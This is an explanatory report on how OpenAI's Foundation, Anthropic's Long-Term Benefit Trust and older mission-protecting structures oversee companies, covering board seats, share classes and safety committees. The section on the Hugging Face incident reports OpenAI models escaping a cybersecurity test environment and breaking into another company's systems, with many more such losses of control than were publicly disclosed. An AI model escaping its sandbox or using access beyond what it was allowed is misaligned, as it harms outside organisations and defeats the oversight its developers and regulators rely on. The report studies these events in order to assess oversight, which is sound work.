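Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, where they must consider investors' interests on all matters except safety and security. This means that when the Foundation reviews the performance of the business's directors, most of its own directors are reviewing themselves.

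Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that if the directors are loyal chiefly to the business, the Foundation's main power, its sole right to appoint the business's board, could mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. A structure can both protect a mission and entrench its directors, and the two effects are hard to tell apart until the directors have to choose between the mission and the business.

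Some directors have other ties too. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which came about two months after the agreements, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares. It calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The shareholdings alone do not prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI, since a director with a conflict can stay out of a decision. But OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and the agreement lets the business's board decide which of its members count as independent.

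OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and he also joined the SSC. The *Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, because OpenAI was under heavy criticism over safety at the time.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to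 the occasion. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Even if OpenAI chose him partly for publicity, the committee now has a member who understands the technical risks and has said publicly how serious he thinks they are. If he resigned in protest, people would notice. But two directors out of eleven cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, and his appointment is too recent to show whether the committee has become stricter.

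### Who does the committee's work?

The members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are all part-time directors, and they oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee. The Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, but it had no chief executive.

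Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible explanation at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Safety research does have to happen where the models are, but someone still has to check it on the Foundation's behalf. The Foundation's board has the final say on what resources it reasonably needs, so it could presumably have demanded staff for the SSC at any time. If the committee has no staff, the directors' own priorities are a more likely cause than a refusal by the business.

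The annual mission report could have clarified some of this. Not For Private Gain said that none had appeared by September 2026, but it expected the first one soon because the restructuring was almost a year old. There was still no obvious sign of it in early December. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI might dispute that the report is late. However, a first report more than a year after the restructuring is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "at least annually."

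Not For Private Gain wants the report to define "safety and security", disclose when and how the SSC has delayed releases, and state how much money and how many staff the committee receives. It also wants the report to explain how OpenAI would keep a promise in its charter of principles to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The agreements require the business to publish that charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so the group does not regard it as legally binding.

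The popular criticism that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring is weaker than it looks. The *Report Card* makes this accusation, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" disappeared. The change seems to have been in the short mission description in the nonprofit's annual tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces this wording from 2016 to 2024 and explains that it still matters because the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. But the agreements protect the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on that point.

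### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the first serious safety failure under the new structure. Who learned of the danger and when is key to judging the Foundation's control. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's account, which was assembled mostly from OpenAI's disclosures.

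| Date (2026) | Who learned what | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | An OpenAI team noticed contact between AI agents that were supposed to be isolated | The team did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Staff dealt with a server crash that the agents had caused | OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
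| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public about an attack, which it also reported to law enforcement | OpenAI realised only afterwards that its models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public about its part in the attack | It began an investigation, and later said the SSC would oversee it |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups published their own | OpenAI promised stronger isolation and monitoring |

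The SSC does not appear in this record until after the attack. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If someone did, the committee had the authority to stop the tests and apparently did not use it. It seems more likely that nobody told it, because the employees who saw the warnings did not think them serious enough to halt an evaluation. In that case the committee lacked the information it needed to use its veto, just as the old board lacked the information it needed to use its power to delay ChatGPT.

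Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That may be too harsh as a legal judgment, since the rule governs decisions by directors and members of the SSC, and as far as anyone outside knows, ordinary employees let the evaluation continue. If so, the rule has a large gap. Engineers and managers make most safety decisions long before a director hears of them, and nothing in the agreements explicitly prevents these employees from considering deadlines or revenue. The directors would have to close the gap, for instance by requiring staff to stop a test and inform the SSC whenever a model leaves its test environment.

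The two delays and this incident are reasonably consistent with each other. OpenAI holds a formal review before a release, in which the SSC can ask questions and withhold its approval, but there is no such review for a test of an unreleased model unless somebody arranges one. The Foundation's control therefore seems to work, at least modestly, on launches, but it failed to prevent a serious accident during development. If the most dangerous moments come before release, as Christiano's worry about automated AI research implies, the Foundation has been overseeing the less important stage.

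OpenAI's defence is that other companies have the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models broke into other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company had since made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In August OpenAI also took steps to slow training while it adopted new safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

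### California goes to court

After the agreements, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta's office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the business as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It attributes these alleged failures to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

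According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so.

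If the state's account is right, the agreement has helped it less than Bonta might have hoped. OpenAI promised his office quarterly meetings and "timely information about its operations", but a year later his lawyers complained that they could not get a full list of incidents. The meetings may have taken place without anyone asking the right questions, but there is no public information about how often they were held or what they covered.

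The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. The state may have chosen these laws because violations are easier to prove. Under charity law, it might have to prove that particular directors neglected their duty to the mission, while a claim of unfair competition can rest on misleading statements to the public. Because the suit doesn't rely on charity law, it may end without a ruling on whether the Foundation has done its job.

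Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than any likely fine.

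### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and might sell shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N shares would still carry the power to appoint directors, and the business could not weaken these shares without the Foundation's approval and notice to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain has still asked OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the SSC's contract with the business, will survive the offering.

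New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for the other shareholders to remove a director, which takes two-thirds of all votes. Suppose every share has one vote and everybody votes. With the Foundation at 26%, the other shareholders have 74% of the votes, and about nine in ten of those would have to go against the director. If the Foundation fell to 15%, a little under eight in ten would be enough. That is still a lot of agreement to expect from thousands of investors, and the Foundation could replace the director with someone similar.

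The share price may matter more, because within minutes of announcing a delay the directors would see how much investors thought the delay had cost, and the value of the Foundation's endowment would fall at the same time. The mission-only rule forbids directors to weigh shareholders' losses in a safety decision, but it can't stop them from knowing about those losses or getting angry calls.

A listing would also give outsiders some leverage, because a listed company must tell investors about its risks and its directors' conflicts of interest. The prospectus might reveal more about the SSC's powers than OpenAI has volunteered so far. According to the *Report Card*, ten state attorneys general have already asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings in connection with the listing. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42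 state attorneys general are investigating how the company handles user safety, personal data and the protection of children.

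## How does Anthropic's trust choose the board, and who can overrule it?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do not sit on the company's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they are meant to supervise. The Trust elects directors and can remove them, but otherwise leaves them to run the company. Its influence therefore depends on whom it chooses and whether anyone can take away its power to choose. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, the Trust kept the right to fill its board seats, but the seven co-founders gained a majority in almost every other shareholder vote.

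### The 2023 design

Anthropic's 2021 funding documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company looked for weaknesses in the plan and replaced the committee with a trust. As Anthropic described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial interest in the company would hold a special class of shares, Class T. Between them, the trustees would know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

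Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

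Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but they make the decision. Each trustee serves for one year and can serve again. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, say the terms are short so that trustees re-evaluate one another often. But a trustee who falls out with the others can therefore lose the seat within a year, which is slightly odd because the trust may one day need a member who is willing to hold out against the rest.

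The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly disproportionate expense. These terms are generous, but trustees can only use them if they know what to ask for.

The design gave the Trust its power in stages. It would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. In any case, it would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company often works better with few people to consult. It also called the Trust an experiment, and wanted to be able to correct mistakes before the trustees had much power. Investors received a board seat at the same time.

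The trustees' only other formal power over the company was a right to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The right to notice did not include a veto, so trustees who disliked such a plan would have to get their directors to stop it.

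### A slow start, and a majority that lasted a month

The Trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Critics complained that the trustees were slow to fill the seats available to them, and the dates partly support this, since the original committee would have made its first choice in 2023. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, came next. Anthropic had explained so little that loops had to infer he was the Trust's choice from the fact that all the other seats were accounted for.

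On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The Trust had now elected four directors on a board that had grown to seven, its first majority and well within the four-year limit. The appointment was also quick by the Trust's own standards, since it had gained the right to a fourth seat only in February, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

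The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and on 7 October loops found the seat still empty. So for more than four months the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei was both chief executive and a director, so he would have decided if the board had split evenly over whether to release a model.

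Nobody has reported such a split. But the trustees could have ruled one out by appointing one person, and they had five months to do it while the company prepared for one of the largest share sales in history. loops urged them to make the appointment quickly. The tie-breaking rule comes from the charter that Anthropic replaced when it listed, so it may have changed. But an empty seat would weaken the Trust under almost any rule, because three votes out of six are enough to block a decision but not to make one.

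### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shareholders had to approve a new share structure before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking them to give the co-founders joint control of most corporate matters. The resulting structure had five share classes and separated the right to profits from the right to vote more thoroughly than most dual-class companies do.

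| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Does it earn profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, at one vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose | No |
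| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, on the same terms as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. According to Zinner, whose account draws on the final prospectus, the Trust needs further approval to fill one of its four seats. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority. How much this weakens the trustees depends on who must approve the fourth director and on what grounds that party can refuse.

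Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F share, so the founders keep 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi. Investors lost that power in the change, and the founders' share can now decide all three seats that the Trust does not fill.

The founders who still belong to Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote the share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, as Lichtenberg explains. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days in a row.

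### When the public and the founders disagree

Suppose the founders support a resolution on executive pay and every public shareholder votes against it. The resolution passes because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. The margin would be wider than that share alone provides, because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders can outvote everyone else while owning about 10% of Anthropic. Amazon and Google, with about 28% between them after the offering, have no vote on the resolution.

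Now suppose that three founders support the resolution, three oppose it and one is undecided. Neither side has a majority inside Founder LLC, so the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 30% of Class A votes are in favour, the Class F share adds about 15 percentage points to the yes side and 35 to the no side, and Class A adds the same. The resolution fails by 70% to 30%, as it would if the Class F share did not exist.

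Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only if at least four of the seven founders do not back the opposing side. As founders leave, fewer people can control the vote. With three remaining, two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes in a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

### When the founders and the trustees disagree

The two groups vote on different seats, so in most disputes over a director, one side decides alone. If a director elected by the Trust keeps voting to release models that the trustees consider dangerous, the trustees can remove and replace that director, and the founders' 50.1% does not count. The trustees have no vote if the founders want to keep an ally in one of the other three seats.

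If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him as chief executive or remove him from the board, where the general vote fills his seat. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would need the board to dismiss him, which takes four of its seven votes. All four of the Trust's seats would have to be filled, and all four directors in them would have to agree. If one sided with the founders, the vote would fail by four to three.

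The trustees could replace the reluctant director, but that would take time and make the conflict public. Even if they chose someone likely to take a danger seriously, the new director would still owe a duty to the company and would not have to do as the trustees wished. A director might have good reasons to refuse.

In the meantime, the founders would take steps of their own. They run the company, know its staff, and can find out what is happening inside it much sooner than the trustees can. They may also be able to overrule the Trust altogether.

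### Who can amend or end the Trust?

Under the 2023 terms, the trustees could change the arrangement with the shareholders' consent. Until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors, the board's consent would also be enough. Without that limit, the trustees could fill the board with people who would approve any change they wanted. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe against the trustees that protects shareholders' interests.

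Anthropic did not publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The Trust would be strong if the threshold was 90%, but it would have little power if a few large investors could quickly reach the threshold together.

In autumn 2026, loops read the charter and found no clause that allowed shareholders to override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The charter also referred to a private voting agreement that the Trust had joined, which loops said might commit the trustees to appointing directors in certain ways.

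Anthropic filed the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders with its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, had called the Trust opaque and noted that its rules were undisclosed. The filing answers the main part of that complaint, but it came three years after Anthropic first asked people to take comfort from the Trust, and only when the company wanted the public to buy its shares.

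The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the founders and employees together now hold a failsafe that in 2023 belonged to a supermajority of shareholders, most of whom were presumably investors.

The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes only on certain matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. An employee who goes to work for a rival loses the shares, according to Rijo.

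It is unclear whom this vote helps. It stops the founders from ending the Trust alone, and a workforce that joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse to help them. But the trustees would probably face an override only in a crisis, after they had replaced directors or moved against the chief executive. In a similar crisis in 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive, but they had to threaten to resign to get their way. Anthropic's employees could vote instead, without risking their jobs or the company, and anyone who had left for a competitor in protest at the founders' conduct would have no vote.

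Employees also own stock that does earn profits, and many would worry about its price if the trustees and the founders fought. As at OpenAI, the best protection is probably staff who know the trustees and have heard their reasons. The trustees would have to build that relationship before they needed it.

### How independent are the trustees?

The current trustees do not seem to need Anthropic's approval, as all of them could resign over a matter of principle and keep their careers. Shah has another full-time job. Richard Fontaine, a former adviser to Senator John McCain, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and foreign policy. Ben Bernanke, who joined in mid-2026, chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist who helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON,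 a group of scientists that advises the American government.

The fifth seat is more concerning. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in early 2026. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

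There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee, and the company had obvious reasons to want a distinguished lawyer for the job. But his move suggests to future trustees that they too could be offered an executive post. The Trust's claim to independence rests on its members gaining nothing from the company's success, and a trustee who hopes for such a post does stand to gain. The people who could offer it are also the ones the Trust is supposed to hold to account. Courts and regulators have long had the same problem with officials who leave to join the firms they supervised, and they often require a waiting period. A two-year wait before former trustees could do paid work for Anthropic would be only a small burden on the company.

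The company is also consulted when trustees are chosen. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, but they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power makes it a controlled company. Anthropic has therefore been able to put a founder on the committee because of the power held by its independent trustees. The committee has no veto, and consulting it may well improve the appointments, but a trustee would have to be fairly determined to appoint someone the founders had just argued against.

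With one seat empty, four trustees can also split evenly, and a tied vote appoints nobody.

There is no publicly known case of the trustees removing a director or imposing one whom management opposed. The trustees may be timid, or Anthropic may have given them no cause to act. In a parting statement that Anthropic published, Robinson praised its leaders' commitment to safety and public benefit. Departing trustees rarely say anything else in a company's own announcement, so the praise is only weak evidence that the trustees had no cause to act.

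### Too little expertise in AI safety?

Shah is the only original trustee left of five, and the Trust lost its one technical specialist in AI safety when Christiano left. The four current trustees come from global health, security policy, central banking and astrophysics, but Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

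The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which arguably takes judgement about people more than knowledge of neural networks. A former central banker has seen what happens when institutions widely thought to be sound turn out not to be. The trustees can also ask the company for information and resources, which they could presumably use to consult specialists.

That answer would be more convincing if the Trust had put specialists on the board. It has chosen senior business people and a former official. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan's experience running Novartis is useful, because a drug company has to prove to sceptical regulators that its products are safe before it sells them. But neither man, nor anyone on the Trust, has made a career of studying how advanced AI models fail. If Anthropic's managers misread a test result, there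 may be no one on the board or the Trust who would notice. Filling one of the vacancies with a safety researcher who owns no Anthropic stock would largely solve this problem, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

### Protection from whom?

Anthropic argues that the new structure keeps investors from pushing the company away from its mission. The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Class F share means that no investor can do much without the founders' help. Without it, public shareholders could fill three board seats and pass any resolution they liked, and they might in time gather enough votes to weaken the Trust. This should be fairly reassuring to someone who mainly fears that investors will make Anthropic reckless.

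It is less reassuring to someone who fears that the founders themselves will make a mistake. They could, for example, honestly persuade themselves that a dangerous model is acceptable because a rival's is worse. The Trust is the only body in the structure that could correct them, and the founders can apparently overrule it if their employees agree. Anthropic's view that safety and profit usually go together may be right, but a founder who believes it strongly will be slow to recognise when the two conflict.

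The founders also have a large financial stake. At the offer price of $83, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. The pledges probably reduce the pull of personal wealth, but they don't remove the incentive to raise the share price, because the founders may want to have more to donate.

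Giving the shares away would hardly reduce the founders' control either. Each founder can give away as much as 98% of their stock and still keep a say over the Class F share, according to Lichtenberg. Rijo found two further agreements in the filing, under which Dario Amodei votes Anthropic shares owned by two charities. The charities cannot revoke these agreements.

In October Anthropic announced that it would put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, to pay for donations and possibly to help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. The 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. They are Class N, so the fund cannot vote against the founders or for the trustees. Like the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the fund is worth more when the company does well, which gives everyone involved another respectable reason to favour growth.

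### After the founders

As the founders leave, the Class F share will lapse, and Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them because they make directors less responsive to investors. A buyer who wanted to change Anthropic's course would need several years of elections to replace the directors whom shareholders elect, and would still control only a minority of seats.

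Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who isn't committed to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This would give Anthropic some protection, but only roughly as much as any other public benefit corporation has, which its founders thought inadequate in 2023.

The Trust's share has no expiry date, and its members have no term limit. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. If overruling the Trust takes the founders' share as well as the employees', as his reading implies, it may also become harder to overrule then. Most of the trustees who will hold that power have probably not joined yet, and the four current trustees will begin choosing them.

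## What happened to other structures built to protect a mission?

The structures at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to have a long record. Other organisations have tried to protect a mission with contracts, advisory councils, trust funds and foundations that hold a company's votes. One of these arrangements lasted nine days, while some have lasted for generations.

### Three attempts at AI companies

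Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. The lab's managers spent years negotiating for more independence, until Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal account of their proposals, which included a partial spin-off and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The managers argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google answered that this made no sense after it had invested so much in the lab.

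The managers had little to bargain with. Alphabet owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so it could refuse. They would have had more leverage before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. After the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of both. That may have given Hassabis more influence over AI than a spun-off lab would have, but Alphabet can take it away at any time.

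Google had also tried outside advice. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, which MIT Technology Review (2019) described as a way to handle moral hazards without press scandals or employee protests. The council was to meet four times that year and make recommendations (Adams, *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*). Within about a week one member had withdrawn, and thousands of Google employees had published an open letter against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigration (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

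Staff rejected Google's choice of members for the council. Google can't have closed the council to escape its criticism, because it never had time to make any. Google could close it in a day because it was not a separate legal entity and nobody else had to agree.

Elon Musk's xAI made a legal commitment in 2023 by incorporating in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an annual outside assessment of its effect on society and a public report, but xAI seems never to have published one. In May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its mission, xAI gave up the status (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). An advocacy group later found the change in state records. A year after the change, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI to a court as a public benefit corporation.

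No known dispute led to this. The people who had adopted the status could drop it, and they apparently didn't have to tell anyone who would object. But OpenAI must give two attorneys general three weeks' notice before its Foundation agrees to change the business's mission.

### Companies that foundations own

Carlsberg, Bosch and Carl Zeiss all belong wholly or partly to industrial foundations, which are self-governing bodies that own businesses and often give money to charity. These foundations are common in northern Europe, especially Denmark. They have no owners, and their boards typically choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Conventional economic theory predicts that companies owned this way will be inefficient, because no owner with personal wealth at stake is watching the managers.

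*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark change owners less often, borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Thomsen says in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that they survive five times as long as other companies.

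Research in other countries suggests the same. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, across 28 countries, foundation-owned firms had environmental, social and governance scores about 8 percentage points higher than conventional firms. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of studies from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

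This is evidence against one worry about Anthropic's Trust, that people with no money at stake will choose directors who run the business badly. It is much weaker evidence that foundations make companies last, because founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so these companies may already have been stronger than average.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 family companies. Half are strong, with an 80% chance of surviving for 50 years, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. The founders of 100 strong companies give them to foundations, which have no effect on survival. We would expect 80 of those 100 companies to survive. Of the other 900, we would expect 320 strong companies and 100 weak ones to survive, or about 47%. The gap of 33 percentage points comes entirely from which companies were given to foundations.

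Researchers can compare companies of similar size, age and industry, but they can't easily find ones whose founders had equally good reasons to expect them to last. A sample of the largest companies also leaves out firms that shrank or failed, whether or not a foundation owned them. Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project that will match foundation-owned companies around the world with comparable ones. That should help, though the Carlsberg Foundation itself owns such a company.

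A company can survive without keeping its promise to the public. A tobacco company, for example, could last a century under a foundation. Stability gives a mission time to work, but it protects a bad strategy or a complacent manager equally well.

### A foundation that used its votes

The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, recently overruled the company's board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the shares but controls more than 70% of the votes, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*. In 2025 Wegovy's sales slowed and the company changed its chief executive. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, then joined the board as an observer, Fortune (2025) reported.

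The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep most of its members, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change. The board said it had considered the Foundation's majority of the votes and would call a shareholders' meeting (Pharmaceutical Executive (2025)). At that meeting, on 14 November 2025, the chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down (Novo Nordisk (2025)), and Sørensen became chair. This was 24 days after the public announcement.

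OpenAI's nonprofit also had clear legal power when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but its decision lasted less than a week. The Foundation's task was easier because it was replacing part-time directors, so few employees had reason to fear for their jobs or shares, and because it had a successor the company already knew. As a board observer, Sørensen had also given the Foundation a direct view of the board's work.

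However, the Foundation used its power mainly to improve the business, and nobody has suggested that the old board was endangering patients. The votes that would let it stop a harmful product also let it push for faster sales of a profitable one. The change put the Foundation's chair in charge of the board that the Foundation supervises, and Deccan Herald listed him as "not independent".

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

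When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement left the brand's social mission to an independent board. The board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, marketing and the use of the trademark. Its independent members would choose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove one unless a majority of the others asked in writing. A former chief counsel of Unilever said the deal was unusual because Unilever could not "run out the clock." Both the terms and the quotation appear in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which argues the independent directors' side of a later lawsuit.

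The arrangement worked fairly well for about two decades. According to the brief, the board kept a Vermont factory from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. Those decisions cost Unilever money, but not much by its standards.

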